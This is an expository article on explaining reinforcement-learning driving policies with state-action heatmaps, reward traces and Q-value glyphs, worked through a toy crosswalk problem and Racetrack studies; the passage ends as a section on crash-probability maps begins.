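# Explaining Autonomous Driving Policies with State-Action Heatmaps and Reward Traces

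## Policies, state-action heatmaps and reward traces

Several times a second, an automated vehicle's software chooses whether to speed up, slow down, steer or carry on as before. It makes this choice using a *policy*, a rule that takes in current information, such as the vehicle's position, its speed and the distance to the car ahead, and returns an action or a probability for each action. Engineers can write a policy by hand. They can also assign numerical scores to what they want from a drive and what they want to avoid, then use an algorithm to find the policy with the highest total score. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that finds such policies by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

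A learned policy may be a table with tens of thousands of entries or a neural network, and neither lets an engineer see at a glance where the car will brake. Two kinds of plot help. A *state-action heatmap* lays out situations on a grid and colours each one by the action the policy picks there or by the expected reward from its actions. A *reward trace* plots the reward collected during a single drive, per step or as a running total. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: a whole policy, one sequence of events, or one action. In these terms, a heatmap explains a policy, a reward trace explains a sequence, and the numbers behind one cell of a heatmap explain a single action.

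### Driving as a Markov decision process

Both plots are based on describing driving as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh et al., 2020) describes the MDP as the de facto standard for problems in which one agent makes a sequence of decisions. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The *state* is the information the controller acts on at one step. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. The *reward* is the number the designer assigns to one step, for example for progress or a collision.

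"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The designer has to put enough information into the state for this to hold. A state that recorded a car's position but not its speed would break the condition, since two cars in the same place at different speeds will be in different places a moment later.

Designers define states and actions in different ways. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) studies a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. The car's nine actions are accelerations from −4 to +4 metres per second squared, and its state is a list of 20 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the car and four others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a highway controller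 with a 29-number state, whose actions are manoeuvres: go faster, go slower, keep the same speed, change lane to the left or change lane to the right.

A much smaller MDP shows how the pieces fit together and can be solved by hand. A car approaches a crosswalk on which a pedestrian is standing. The car is *d* = 1, 2, 3 or 4 cells away, and its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, which makes twelve states. At each step the car brakes (speed falls by 1), holds its speed, or accelerates (speed rises by 1), though its speed always stays between 0 and 2. For now, we assume the brakes always work. The car then moves as many cells as its new speed. It earns a reward of 1 for each cell it moves, but a move that reaches the crosswalk earns −100 instead and ends the run. A *run* is one drive from a starting state to its end, recorded as a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The pedestrian never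 leaves, so a car that has stopped before the crosswalk can stay there indefinitely at zero reward.

### Returns, Q-values and the Bellman equation

The controller's aim is to collect as much as possible over the whole run, which may mean giving something up at the next step. The quantity it maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

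G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In the crosswalk problem, γ = 0.9, so a cell gained immediately counts for 1, one gained a step later for 0.9, and one gained two steps later for 0.81. Kiran and colleagues explain that a low γ leads to short-sighted behaviour, while a γ near 1 gives the distant future nearly the same weight as the present.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. Q-values make choosing easy, because the best policy simply takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. What makes them computable is that the Q-value of a state depends on the Q-values of the states that can follow it. This is the Bellman equation, here in its form for the best policy:

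Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

In this equation, r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state the car lands in, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over all the states the car might land in. For a policy other than the best one, the Q-value of the action that policy takes in s′ replaces the maximum. In the crosswalk problem with reliable brakes, each action has only one outcome, so no averaging is needed.

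The calculation starts next to the crosswalk and works outwards. At d = 1, a stationary car can stay where it is for a return of 0. A car at speed 1 can brake to a stop, also for a return of 0, while holding its speed or accelerating gives −100. For a car at speed 2, all three actions give −100, because even braking only slows it to speed 1, which still carries it onto the crosswalk.

From d = 2, the car can gain only one more free cell, and the best return is 1 at every speed. A car at speed 1 gets this return by holding its speed: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. If it brakes, it stands still for a step before setting off again, and the delay reduces the reward to 0.9. If it accelerates, it moves two cells and hits the pedestrian.

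At d = 3, a car at speed 1 that holds its speed moves forward one cell to d = 2, where the remaining return is 1, so holding has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Braking has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. Accelerating gives the largest immediate reward, 2, but puts the car at d = 1 with speed 2, the hopeless state, so its Q-value is 2 + 0.9 × (−100) = −88.

One cell further back the same action is the best one. From d = 4 and speed 1, accelerating takes the car to d = 2 at speed 2, where braking still works, and is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. Holding is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. Braking leads to a standstill at d = 4, where the best return is again 2.71, one step later, and so is worth 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.439. The Q-values for a car at speed 1 are then:

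| Distance | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | 2.439 | 2.71 | 2.9 |
| d = 3 | 1.71 | 1.9 | −88 |
| d = 2 | 0.9 | 1 | −100 |
| d = 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

This method needs the transition probabilities in advance, and in traffic nobody has them. *Q-learning* works without them. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step, it moves the entry for the action just taken part of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted best entry for the new state. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network (a deep Q-network) takes the state as input, outputs an estimate for every action, and learns by reducing the difference between its estimate and the same target.

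Kiran and colleagues report that tabular Q-learning is certain to converge on the right values if the car tries every action in every state infinitely often. No real training run meets that condition, and the guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Networks are still the usual choice for driving because the number of state-action pairs grows exponentially with the number of features in the state, as Zhu and Zhao (2021) point out in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*. A heatmap of a learned policy therefore shows estimates, some of which may be wrong.

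### From Q-values to a heatmap

*Handling Control System Optimality* (2026) prints a table of Q-values for a steering controller after 110 rounds of Q-learning. Each row is a combination of the car's sideways position and heading, each column is a steering angle, and the best value in each row is underlined. A heatmap shows the same information but places neighbouring situations next to each other and uses colour instead of underlining.

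Pierré, in *Frozenlake benchmark*, gives the recipe in code, for a small game in which a character has to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. For every state the program takes the highest Q-value and notes which action it belongs to. It arranges the states in the shape of the map, colours each tile by that highest value, and prints an arrow on the tile for the action. In a driving problem the axes are usually quantities such as distance and speed instead of places on a map. For the crosswalk the result is this grid, with the chosen action and its Q-value in each cell:

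| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | accelerate, 2.71 | accelerate, 2.9 | hold or accelerate, 2.9 |
| d = 3 | accelerate, 1.9 | hold, 1.9 | brake, 1.9 |
| d = 2 | accelerate, 1 | hold, 1 | brake, 1 |
| d = 1 | brake or hold, 0 | brake, 0 | any, −100 |

Reading along the rows shows a simple policy. Each distance has a target speed (2 at four cells, 1 at three or two cells, and 0 at one cell), and the car takes the action that brings it closest to that speed. This rule follows from the rewards and the way the car moves, although nobody wrote it down, and it would be hard to spot in a plain list of 36 Q-values. An engineer could also check the rule against common sense, and would be right to ask why a car four cells from a pedestrian speeds up.

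The colours also hide some information. If the heatmap shades each cell by its best Q-value on a linear scale, the scale has to run from −100 to 2.9. Eleven of the twelve cells then fall in the top 3% of the scale and look alike, and only the remaining cell looks dark. Colouring by action avoids this but gives every decision the same weight. The *margin* is the gap between the Q-value of the chosen action and that of an alternative. At speed 1, the margin of accelerating over holding is only 0.19 at d = 4, while the margin of holding over accelerating is 89.9 at d = 3. These adjacent cells differ in colour, but the colours don't show that the wrong action loses only a fraction of a cell at d = 4 and causes a collision at d = 3.

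In the cell at d = 1 and speed 2, every action is worth −100, so the colour plotted there is arbitrary. The usual command for finding the best action returns the first of several equal ones, so the cell gets the colour of whichever action the program lists first. If that action is braking, a reader would conclude that the controller can still prevent the crash, when the crash is already certain. The cells at d = 3 show how to avoid reaching this state, by holding at speed 1 or braking at speed 2.

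Pierré ran into a milder form of the problem. On tiles where the program had learned nothing, all Q-values were still zero, and those tiles would have been given a left arrow because action 0 was "left". The code therefore prints an arrow only where the best Q-value is above zero. That works on the frozen lake, where no reward is negative. On the crosswalk, this rule would correctly blank the hopeless cell, but it would also blank the cell at d = 1 and speed 1, where the best value is exactly 0 and the car must brake to avoid hitting the pedestrian. A safer rule for driving is to leave a cell blank when all its actions have the same Q-value.

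### What a slice leaves out

Twelve states fit on one grid because the state has only two variables. A third variable would require either several grids or a *slice*, a two-dimensional view in which every other variable stays fixed. The crosswalk heatmap is a slice of a slightly larger problem in which a pedestrian may or may not be present. In the slice where the crosswalk is empty and crossing it carries no penalty, a car with the same reward for progress would accelerate whenever it could.

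*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a controller for a car approaching a crosswalk where a large parked vehicle blocks part of the view. The state consists of the car's speed, from 0 to 10 metres per second in steps of 1, its distance along a 60-metre path in half-metre steps, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. Counting end points, there are 11 × 121 × 2 = 2,662 states. Two heatmaps would show them all, one with a pedestrian crossing and one without.

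Those two heatmaps would still not quite show what the car does. The parked vehicle often hides whether anyone is crossing, so the controller uses the probability that someone is. It weights the Q-values for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" by that probability and takes the action with the highest weighted sum. That action may not be the best in either heatmap, just as an unsure driver might creep forward but would stop if they knew someone was crossing and drive on if they knew no one was.

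In Thornton's simulation with a hidden pedestrian, the car slowed to about 2 metres per second and got stuck behind the parked vehicle. This happened partly because a separate steering planner looks ahead a shorter distance at lower speeds, and at that speed it could no longer plan a way round. No slice of the speed policy would show this, because the planner is not part of that policy.

When the state has many variables, a slice covers very little of the state space. A heatmap of position against speed for the car in Xie and Liu's intersection holds 18 of the 20 state variables fixed. Two of those hardly matter because the car only drives straight ahead, but the other 16 are the positions and velocities of the four other vehicles. Dividing each variable into ten levels gives 10²⁰ cells, and one slice shows 100 of them. There are 190 ways to choose the two axes and, for each choice, 10¹⁸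 ways to fix the remaining variables.

A drive also doesn't stay within the slice shown by one heatmap. The simulation advances a quarter of a second per step, and the other cars move in that time, so the next decision belongs to a different heatmap. Tracing a path across a single heatmap therefore gives the wrong answer here, although it works in the crosswalk problem.

Yan and colleagues' controller takes four neighbouring cars as input. When one is missing, the software substitutes an imaginary car at the edge of the controlled car's perception range, travelling at the speed limit if it is ahead and standing still if it is behind. Even a slice for an empty road therefore uses fixed positions and speeds for four imaginary cars. Anyone who publishes a slice needs to state the fixed values and ought to show slices for a few others, since a pattern that disappears when one car moves five metres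 describes the policy poorly.

### Reward traces

A reward trace avoids the problem of dimensions by following only the states that one drive passes through. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) presents Vizarel, a tool that draws such traces. Reward is a single number at each step, so the plot is a line, with the steps of one run along the horizontal axis. The user reads it next to a plot of the states, or a rendered image of the scene, to find out which situations earned the reward. Where the reward is a sum of separate parts, called *reward components*, the tool can draw a line for each. For a car, one line might show progress and another comfort, so the user could see which component caused a drop in the total.

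Two drives in the crosswalk problem illustrate the uses and limits of a reward trace. Both start at d = 4 and speed 1. The fast drive accelerates and then brakes twice, earning rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The slow drive holds its speed for three steps and then brakes to a stop, earning 1, 1, 1 and 0. The running totals are 2, 3, 3 for the fast drive and 1, 2, 3, 3 for the slow drive. Both cars stop one cell short of the crosswalk with a total reward of 3.

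The two drives have the same total reward, but the controller chooses the fast one because future rewards are discounted. The fast drive's return is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, and the slow drive's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. These match the Q-values for accelerating and holding at d = 4. With γ = 1, braking, holding and accelerating from that state would all have a value of 3, so the controller would have no reason to favour accelerating. The answer to the engineer's question is therefore that the car speeds up towards a pedestrian because the designer chose γ = 0.9 and nothing in the model makes speed risky. A trace of undiscounted reward can't show this, so anyone comparing a trace with a heatmap has to know whether the trace includes the discount.

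### When the brakes can fail

Now suppose that each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1, leaving the speed unchanged. The fast drive first brakes at d = 2 and speed 2, where a failure carries the car onto the crosswalk. If that attempt works, it must brake again at d = 1 and speed 1, where a failure has the same result. The fast drive therefore crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The slow drive depends on a single braking attempt, so it crashes with probability 0.1.

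The traces of successful drives do not change. A successful fast drive still earns 2, 1, 0, and a slow one still earns 1, 1, 1, so someone shown one good example of each cannot tell that the fast plan is nearly twice as dangerous. Crashed runs look different because they end in a drop of 100, but they appear only if someone collects enough runs and keeps the failures. Deshpande and colleagues make the related point, from their own debugging, that there must be enough runs to cover the state space, because the coverage limits what an engineer can find out later.

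The heatmap from before is no better, because it rests on the assumption that brakes work. Solving the Bellman equation again with the failure probability in it, this time averaging over the two outcomes of each braking attempt, changes the chosen action in four of the twelve cells. At d = 4 and speed 1 the car now holds instead of accelerating. At d = 2 and speed 1 it brakes instead of holding, which means that it aims to stop one cell early and keeps the last cell in reserve for a second attempt. Three plans from d = 4 and speed 1 then compare as follows:

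| Plan | Total reward if the brakes work | Chance of a crash | Expected return with unreliable brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 19% | −13.48 |
| Slow | 3 | 10% | −4.58 |
| Stop one cell early | 2 | 1% | 1.252 |

The safest plan earns the least reward in its trace when nothing goes wrong. The recalculated Q-values rank the plans by safety here only because crashes are frequent and the penalty of 100 is large compared with a few cells of progress. A Q-value averages everything included in the reward, so it can rise even when a crash becomes more likely.

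A policy can earn more reward than another and still crash more often. Xie and Liu trained four algorithms on their intersection, five times each, and tested the resulting policies on 20,000 runs per algorithm. They measured how far each algorithm's mean discounted reward fell below that of a reference solution that avoided collisions from every starting position. The average shortfall was 18.40 for a deep Q-network and 20.98 for fitted value iteration, which learns the value of states and uses a model of the car's motion to choose actions. The deep Q-network therefore earned more reward, but it crashed 79 times, compared with 20 for fitted value iteration. A method that learns from complete simulated drives crashed once, and an actor-critic method, in which one network picks actions and another scores them, crashed 26 times. The actor-critic method also earned more reward than fitted value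 iteration while crashing more often.

Xie and Liu attribute the mismatch to the rarity of collisions, since a few dozen hardly change an average over 20,000 runs. Rarity also makes crashes hard to find in reward traces. The deep Q-network had 79 crashes in 20,000 runs, so a random sample of 20 of its traces would have about an 8% chance of including one.

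## Racetrack: the chosen action and its value in every state

The crosswalk problem has twelve states, and its Q-values are exact. Racetrack, a driving game used as a benchmark for decision-making algorithms, has tens of thousands of states. A computer can still evaluate a policy in every state, but the policy is often a neural network, so a heatmap of it shows estimates. In one set of trained networks, some of these estimates were values that no drive could achieve.

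*Tracking the Race* (Gros, 2021) models Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game, as an MDP. The track is a grid of start cells, goal cells, free road and walls. The state consists of the car's position (x, y) and its velocity in each of the two directions. An action changes each velocity component by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine possible accelerations, including the "zero action" that leaves the velocity unchanged. The car then moves in a straight line by its new velocity, and it crashes if that line meets a wall or leaves the map.

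The road is slippery, so the acceleration has no effect with probability 0.1. If the policy chooses the acceleration (−1, 1) for a car at (5, 5) with velocity (2, 0), the car moves to (6, 6) with probability 0.9 and to (7, 5) with probability 0.1. If (7, 5) is a wall, the car has a 10% chance of crashing.

The game leaves out traffic, weather and the mechanics of a car, but the driver still has to plan ahead. A car at speed 5 that slows by one at every step covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells before it stops, and more if it slips.

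In Gros's standard set-up, the car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for crashing and 0 for every other step. Slow driving isn't penalised directly, so the incentive to finish quickly comes from the discount factor. The network takes 15 numbers as input (the four state variables, eight distances to walls and three distances to the goal) and outputs nine Q-values, one for each acceleration.

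### Viewers for other decision processes

At least two tools for inspecting MDPs were available when researchers started drawing Racetrack policies. In 2016 McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues presented MDPvis, a viewer for any MDP, in *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*. It generalises an earlier viewer for wildfire management, and its main example is a policy that decides whether to fight a wildfire or let it burn. MDPvis runs a simulator many times under one policy and plots the runs together. Histograms show how a state variable is distributed at one time step, and fan charts show how its spread changes over time. When a user filters the runs, the other plots update. For example, a user who selects only the fires that the policy left to burn should see more of them at the start and end of the season than in the dry middle. If the dates show no pattern, something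 is probably wrong with the policy or the simulator.

McGregor and colleagues also list 26 questions for testing an MDP. One is whether a policy with a better expected value has a higher risk of catastrophe, as the deep Q-network did at Xie and Liu's intersection. MDPvis does not draw the policy across all states. McGregor and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because a policy tends to stay in one region of the state space and the simulated runs cover that region. This argument is weaker for a car, because the states that matter most for safety may be ones it rarely enters.

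*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents PolicyExplainer, software that shows Q-values. Each state gets a row of small rectangles, one per action, coloured by Q-value. Users can click on them to ask why the policy takes an action, why it does not take another, and when it takes a given action. To answer, the software fits a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the state variables) that reproduces the policy's choice in at least 99% of states. The answer to "why" is the list of tests that leads to the action. For "why not", the software finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the other action and shows the lists for both states.

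Ten computer science students compared these displays with written explanations and preferred the displays. They took an average of 40 seconds to understand a "why" answer from the displays and 98 seconds from the text. For "when" questions, both averages were about 56 seconds, but the text average excludes attempts that participants abandoned.

PolicyExplainer also ranks states by how much the choice of action matters. It measures this as *criticality*, the highest Q-value in a state minus the average over all its actions. In the crosswalk problem with reliable brakes, a car at speed 1 has a criticality of 0.22 at four cells and 30.03 at three cells, so an engineer following the ranking would correctly examine the three-cell state first. The hopeless state at one cell and speed 2 would come last, with a criticality of 0, because every action there is equally bad.

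### Three symbols for one state

*Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, also from 2022, presents a tool that Groß, Klauck and colleagues designed for engineers who have to decide whether a learned policy is fit for use. (Gros, who wrote the thesis, is a co-author and a different person from Groß.) The tool adds the network's Q-values to *TraceVis*, a viewer for runs and crash probabilities. The user starts with an overview of many states, looks for those where the policy's choice of action seems dangerous or uncertain, and runs the policy from them to see what happens.

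The overview places a small symbol, or glyph, on the map for each state. The three kinds of glyph show progressively more of the nine Q-values.

A raindrop shows the **chosen action**. Its tip points in the direction of the acceleration with the highest Q-value. Its colour also shows the direction, so that regions with the same choice stand out when the user zooms out and the shapes become too small to see. For the zero action, the drop is black and points straight up out of the map, so it looks like a disc from above.

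A map of chosen actions can mislead about safety even when every symbol on it is accurate. Gros trained one network to copy a planner that always finds a shortest route, and another by deep Q-learning. When the car started at rest in a random place on a road where it could not slip, the copying network chose an optimal action 95.65% of the time and the Q-learning network only 70.6%. Yet the copying network reached the goal in 57.1% of 10,000 runs, while the Q-learning network reached it in all of them. Checking the two maps cell by cell against the planner would therefore have favored the network that failed more often. The shortest routes run close to walls, where a single wrong move is fatal, and the Q-learning network took longer routes that stayed away from them.

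**Directional aggregation.** The second symbol is also a raindrop, but it combines all nine actions. The tool first scales each Q-value qᵢ to a number ωᵢ between −1 and 1, in one of two ways:

ωᵢ = qᵢ / 100, cut off at −1 and 1 (clamped range)

ωᵢ = qᵢ / q_max (full range)

Here q_max is the largest absolute Q-value in the policy, or in the whole set of policies on display. The tool then averages the nine accelerations aᵢ, using the scaled Q-values as weights:

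d = (1/9) · (ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ω₉a₉)

The raindrop points in the direction of d and gets longer as d does. An action with a negative Q-value contributes to d in the opposite direction, so a wall on the right turns the raindrop toward the left.

Groß and colleagues intend this symbol to show how certain a decision is, but the average can point away from the action the car takes. Suppose that accelerating to the right, (1, 0), has a Q-value of 90 and is the best choice. The two diagonals on that side, (1, 1) and (1, −1), lead into walls and have a Q-value of −100, and the other six actions have 80. The vertical parts cancel, and the horizontal part is (0.9 − 1 − 1 − 3 × 0.8) / 9 = −0.39, so the symbol points to the left even though the car accelerates to the right.

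The symbol can also fail to show whether a state is good or bad. The nine accelerations add up to zero, so whenever all nine Q-values are equal, d is zero and the symbol is a black disc, whether those values are 90 or −100. The zero action has no direction, so it never contributes to d, however high its Q-value is.

The third symbol, the **Q-Glyph**, avoids these problems by showing each Q-value separately. Eight triangular spikes sit around a circle, one for each direction of acceleration, and a ring in the middle stands for the zero action. Spikes point outwards for positive Q-values and inwards for negative ones, and the ring grows in the same directions. Colour shows the same values on a scale with one hue for positive and another for negative. Because several spikes often look alike, a faint grid pattern marks the action with the highest Q-value. In the example above, where the car is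 driving through a gap, a Q-Glyph would show two long spikes pointing inwards on the right and a marked spike pointing outwards between them.

### Four variables on a flat map

A Racetrack state has four variables and a map has two dimensions, so an ordinary heatmap would show only one velocity at a time. The tool can do this, but it can also show many velocities at once. The user picks them from a small grid in the corner of the screen, and the tool shrinks the symbols and arranges them in the same layout inside each map cell, making each cell a small heatmap over velocity. The symbol at the centre of a cell is for a stationary car in that cell, and the symbol at the right-hand edge is for a car there moving fast to the right.

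The tool uses the remaining third dimension to compare policies by stacking them above one another. Groß and colleagues suggest three kinds of stack: one policy at different stages of training, policies trained with different discount factors, and policies that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training.

The largest test used a map called Maze, which has 606 free cells. Each component of the velocity ranges from −5 to 5, giving 11 × 11 = 121 velocities and 606 × 121 = 73,326 states. Evaluating ten policies in all of these states took 733,260 network runs, which produced about 6.6 million Q-values in 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer. Computing time is therefore not an obstacle at this size, but 73,326 symbols are too many for a person to inspect closely. The game itself sets no upper bound on velocity, so "every state" means every state within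 the speed limit used here.

A competent driver would never enter many of those states. Gros's thesis leaves out tests that place cars on the start line at a random velocity, because more of those starts were hopeless than solvable. A full map of the state space mixes such states with those where the decision matters, and can mark both with equally definite symbols.

The layout also depends on the state containing only position and velocity. The same research groups later added other cars to the game. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues called it "very unclear" how to extend the earlier displays to traffic, and they left Q-values to future work.

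### Can people use it?

Groß and colleagues tested the tool on 20 people who already knew about MDPs, policies and neural network training. Participants read a manual and spent one to two hours with the tool. They correctly answered 84% of the multiple-choice questions about single policies, such as where a policy was weak or undecided.

Participants next used Q-Glyphs to find regions where a policy had become worse with more training. They identified 80% of the regions correctly when they chose from a list of candidates. When they searched for such regions themselves, 95% of their answers were correct. Searching may have been easier because participants could answer with the most obvious region and ignore the doubtful ones.

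When asked which symbol they liked best, 55% of users chose the simplest one, the chosen action. Another 30%, mostly the more experienced users, preferred the Q-Glyph. Users had the most trouble with stacks of symbols.

Nobody in the study attempted the same tasks with an ordinary heatmap, a table of success rates or a plot of reward during training, so we don't know whether the symbols are better than any of these. The results do show that people with the right background can learn to read the symbols in an afternoon. The study did not test whether such people would then approve safe policies and reject unsafe ones.

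A case study by the same researchers shows more clearly what the tool is for. They compared a policy at the end of training on Maze with a copy saved after 70% of the training runs, using the chosen-action symbols for a stationary car. In several places near the bottom of the map, the earlier policy set off towards the goal while the final policy stood still. Q-Glyphs for those places showed that the Q-values had hardly changed, but the wrong action now had the highest value. The researchers concluded from this zero-velocity view that an engineer should use the earlier policy, but they gave no success rates for either policy.

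Such a small change can stop a car permanently. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the best acceleration from a standstill is worth 80. Waiting for one step and then accelerating is worth 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. If the network's estimates are off by one point, waiting may get the higher estimate. The car then waits, ends up in the same state, and waits again. It never reaches the goal or crashes, so its true return is 0.

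A reader can therefore use the plot to catch some of the network's errors without running a simulation. Where a stationary car chooses the zero action, the true Q-value of that action under the policy is 0, so a clearly positive ring in the middle of the Q-Glyph means the network's estimate is wrong.

The other comparisons revealed similar faults. On River, a map with several goals, one random seed produced a policy that drove to the upper-left goal even when another was much closer, because it had found that goal first in training. A different seed produced a policy that usually drove to the closest goal but stood still in some cells. An average success rate would reflect these failures but not show where on the map they occur.

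### Q-values that no drive could earn

The rewards in these experiments lay between −100 and 100. A run earns a nonzero reward only once, at its end, and discounting can only shrink it, so the return and every true Q-value must also lie between −100 and 100. The networks' positive Q-values went only slightly above 100, but some of their negative ones fell below −1500. Values that low cannot be accurate estimates of return, because a crash earns −100 and ends the run.

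Groß and colleagues decided, together with experts on the game, to clamp the values for display, and they kept the full range as an option. The two scalings treat the same Q-values very differently. If q_max is 1500, they give:

| Q-value | Clamped range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| −100 | −1 | −0.07 |
| −400 | −1 | −0.27 |
| −1500 | −1 | −1 |

Clamping keeps the difference between 90 and 40 visible, which matters for most decisions, but it makes a correct forecast of a certain crash look the same as a wildly wrong number. A Q-Glyph with nine full-length spikes and rings pointing inwards could mean that the car is certain to crash, or that the network's estimates for that state are unreliable. Using the full range exposes the impossible values but squeezes everything from −100 to 100 into the middle 7% of the scale. It also makes a policy's colours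 depend on which other policies are loaded, because one badly trained policy raises q_max and makes all the others look paler.

Groß and colleagues do not investigate how a network arrives at −1500, but research on Q-learning offers a plausible mechanism. The network learns from targets that contain its own estimates for the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. It also generalises, so changing its estimate for one state shifts its estimates for others. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) use a two-state example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* to explain how this combination can go wrong. All rewards are zero, so the true values are also zero. The model has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w.

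Suppose training updates only the first state, which leads to the second. Its target is γ · 2w, or 1.98w when γ = 0.99. Moving w to this target nearly doubles the estimates for both states, so the next target is even further from zero, whether w is positive or negative. Starting from w = −100, four full updates give −100 × 1.98⁴ ≈ −1,537. If training also visited the second state often enough, it would pull the estimates back towards zero.

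van Hasselt and colleagues went on to measure how often this happens in practice, with many variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari video games. The largest possible return in their set-up was also 100, and they used the name *soft divergence* for estimates beyond it. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often shot past a million, though they usually came back down, and none grew without limit. Variants that compute their targets from an older, frozen copy of the network were much more stable. Gros's training method uses such a copy, so the 61% should not be carried over to Racetrack.

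Errors are most likely in states that training rarely visits. Even with a table instead of a network, *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) found that after 50,000 training runs the remaining wrong actions were all in rarely visited states far from the start. A network estimates values for such states by generalising from others. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) points out that this sometimes introduces errors, which bootstrapping then spreads to other states. A viewer that shows all 121 velocities in every cell will display many rarely visited states.

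Generalisation can also work well. Gros counted how often the car visited each cell during training and found one in a corner of the map that it had entered only four times, never at zero velocity. The car still drove to the goal when it was placed there at rest. Counts like these would be useful alongside the Q-value map, since they show which values are based on experience and which are extrapolated.

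Errors can push values up as well as down. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes the best-known cause of overestimation, which is that Q-learning always takes the maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose all nine actions in a state are really worth 50, and each estimate is independently off by 5, up or down with equal chance. The highest estimate will be 55 unless all nine errors are negative, which has a 1 in 512 chance. A heatmap coloured by the best Q-value would almost always show 55, and the inflated number would enter the targets for earlier states. The standard remedy, Double DQN, chooses the action with one copy of the network and evaluates it with another. Nagarajan and colleagues report that overestimation persists because the two copies are closely related. Their method, which trains two separate sets of Q-values, reduced it further. For a driving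 policy, overestimation is more worrying than underestimation because it can make a dangerous state look safe.

### Reading colour as outcome or as confidence

A policy with impossible Q-values can still drive well, because the car's choice depends only on which action has the highest value. Subtracting 1,000 from all nine Q-values in a state would distort the heatmap's colours without changing how the car drives. *Elastic Step DQN* (2022) reports a case where runs with Q-values above the possible maximum performed very well, while runs with values inside the possible range had mixed results.

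Q-values within the possible range can also be wrong. Gros drew a heatmap of the best Q-value in each cell at zero velocity for a policy that had learned to reach the goal and then lost the ability. The colour scale stopped at 90, which is a possible return. But the values fell towards the goal when they should have risen, so they did not guide the car there. Gros traces the failure to a discount factor too close to 1. When γ = 1, reaching the goal in five steps gives the same return as reaching it in five hundred, so the network's estimates for all states converge until they no longer distinguish one state from another. This is the strongest case for drawing the map, since no single Q-value in it would have looked suspicious.

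Even an exact Q-value combines safety and distance in one number. With a reward of 100 for the goal, −100 for a crash and γ = 0.99, a car whose next move has a 90% chance of reaching the goal and a 10% chance of slipping into a wall has a Q-value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. A car that is certain to reach the goal on its 23rd move has a Q-value of 100 × 0.99²² = 80.2. The two would have almost the same colour, although only the first can crash.

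One way to check whether a colour matches real outcomes is to collect the states that the network values at about 80, run the policy from each of them many times and compare the average return with 80. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a related check that works on recorded data. It groups state-action pairs by predicted Q-value, compares the predictions with what the next step implies, and corrects them group by group. On recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one version of the correction reduced the mismatch to between 77% and 79% of its original size.

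Groß and colleagues read Q-values as outcomes and also as the network's confidence in each action, and this second reading is the weakest part of the design. A Q-value is a forecast of return and contains no measure of how reliable the forecast is. The network outputs nine definite numbers for any state, whether that state appeared in training thousands of times or never. One of the three HIV researchers who tried PolicyExplainer on a drug-treatment policy suggested replacing the Q-values with confidence values. These would need a different calculation, such as training several networks and measuring how far they disagree. The stack of policies trained with different random seeds comes close to this, because training did not settle on one action in the cells where those policies differ.

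Similar colours within one Q-Glyph are just as easy to misread. They may mean that the network has failed to learn which action is better, or that the actions are about equally good. In the standstill example, waiting for one step loses 0.8 points on a scale that is 200 points wide, so even perfect Q-values would have similar colours. McGregor and colleagues recommend testing such states to find out whether the near-tie is real or comes from a bug. In Racetrack, the user can do this easily by clicking on the symbol, which makes the tool run the policy from that state. Because the road is slippery, one run that reaches the goal is weak evidence, and the user has to repeat it often enough to see how frequently the car crashes.

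## Crash probability, from Racetrack simulations to road mileage

A *crash-probability map* colours each starting state on a track by how often runs from it end in a crash. To draw one, an engineer runs the policy thousands of times from every cell and records how each run ends. The map doesn't rely on the network's own Q-values, so errors in them cannot distort its colours. Researchers at Saarland University published the underlying method, *deep statistical model checking*, in 2020. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) gives the full account, with larger experiments.

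### From a policy to a probability

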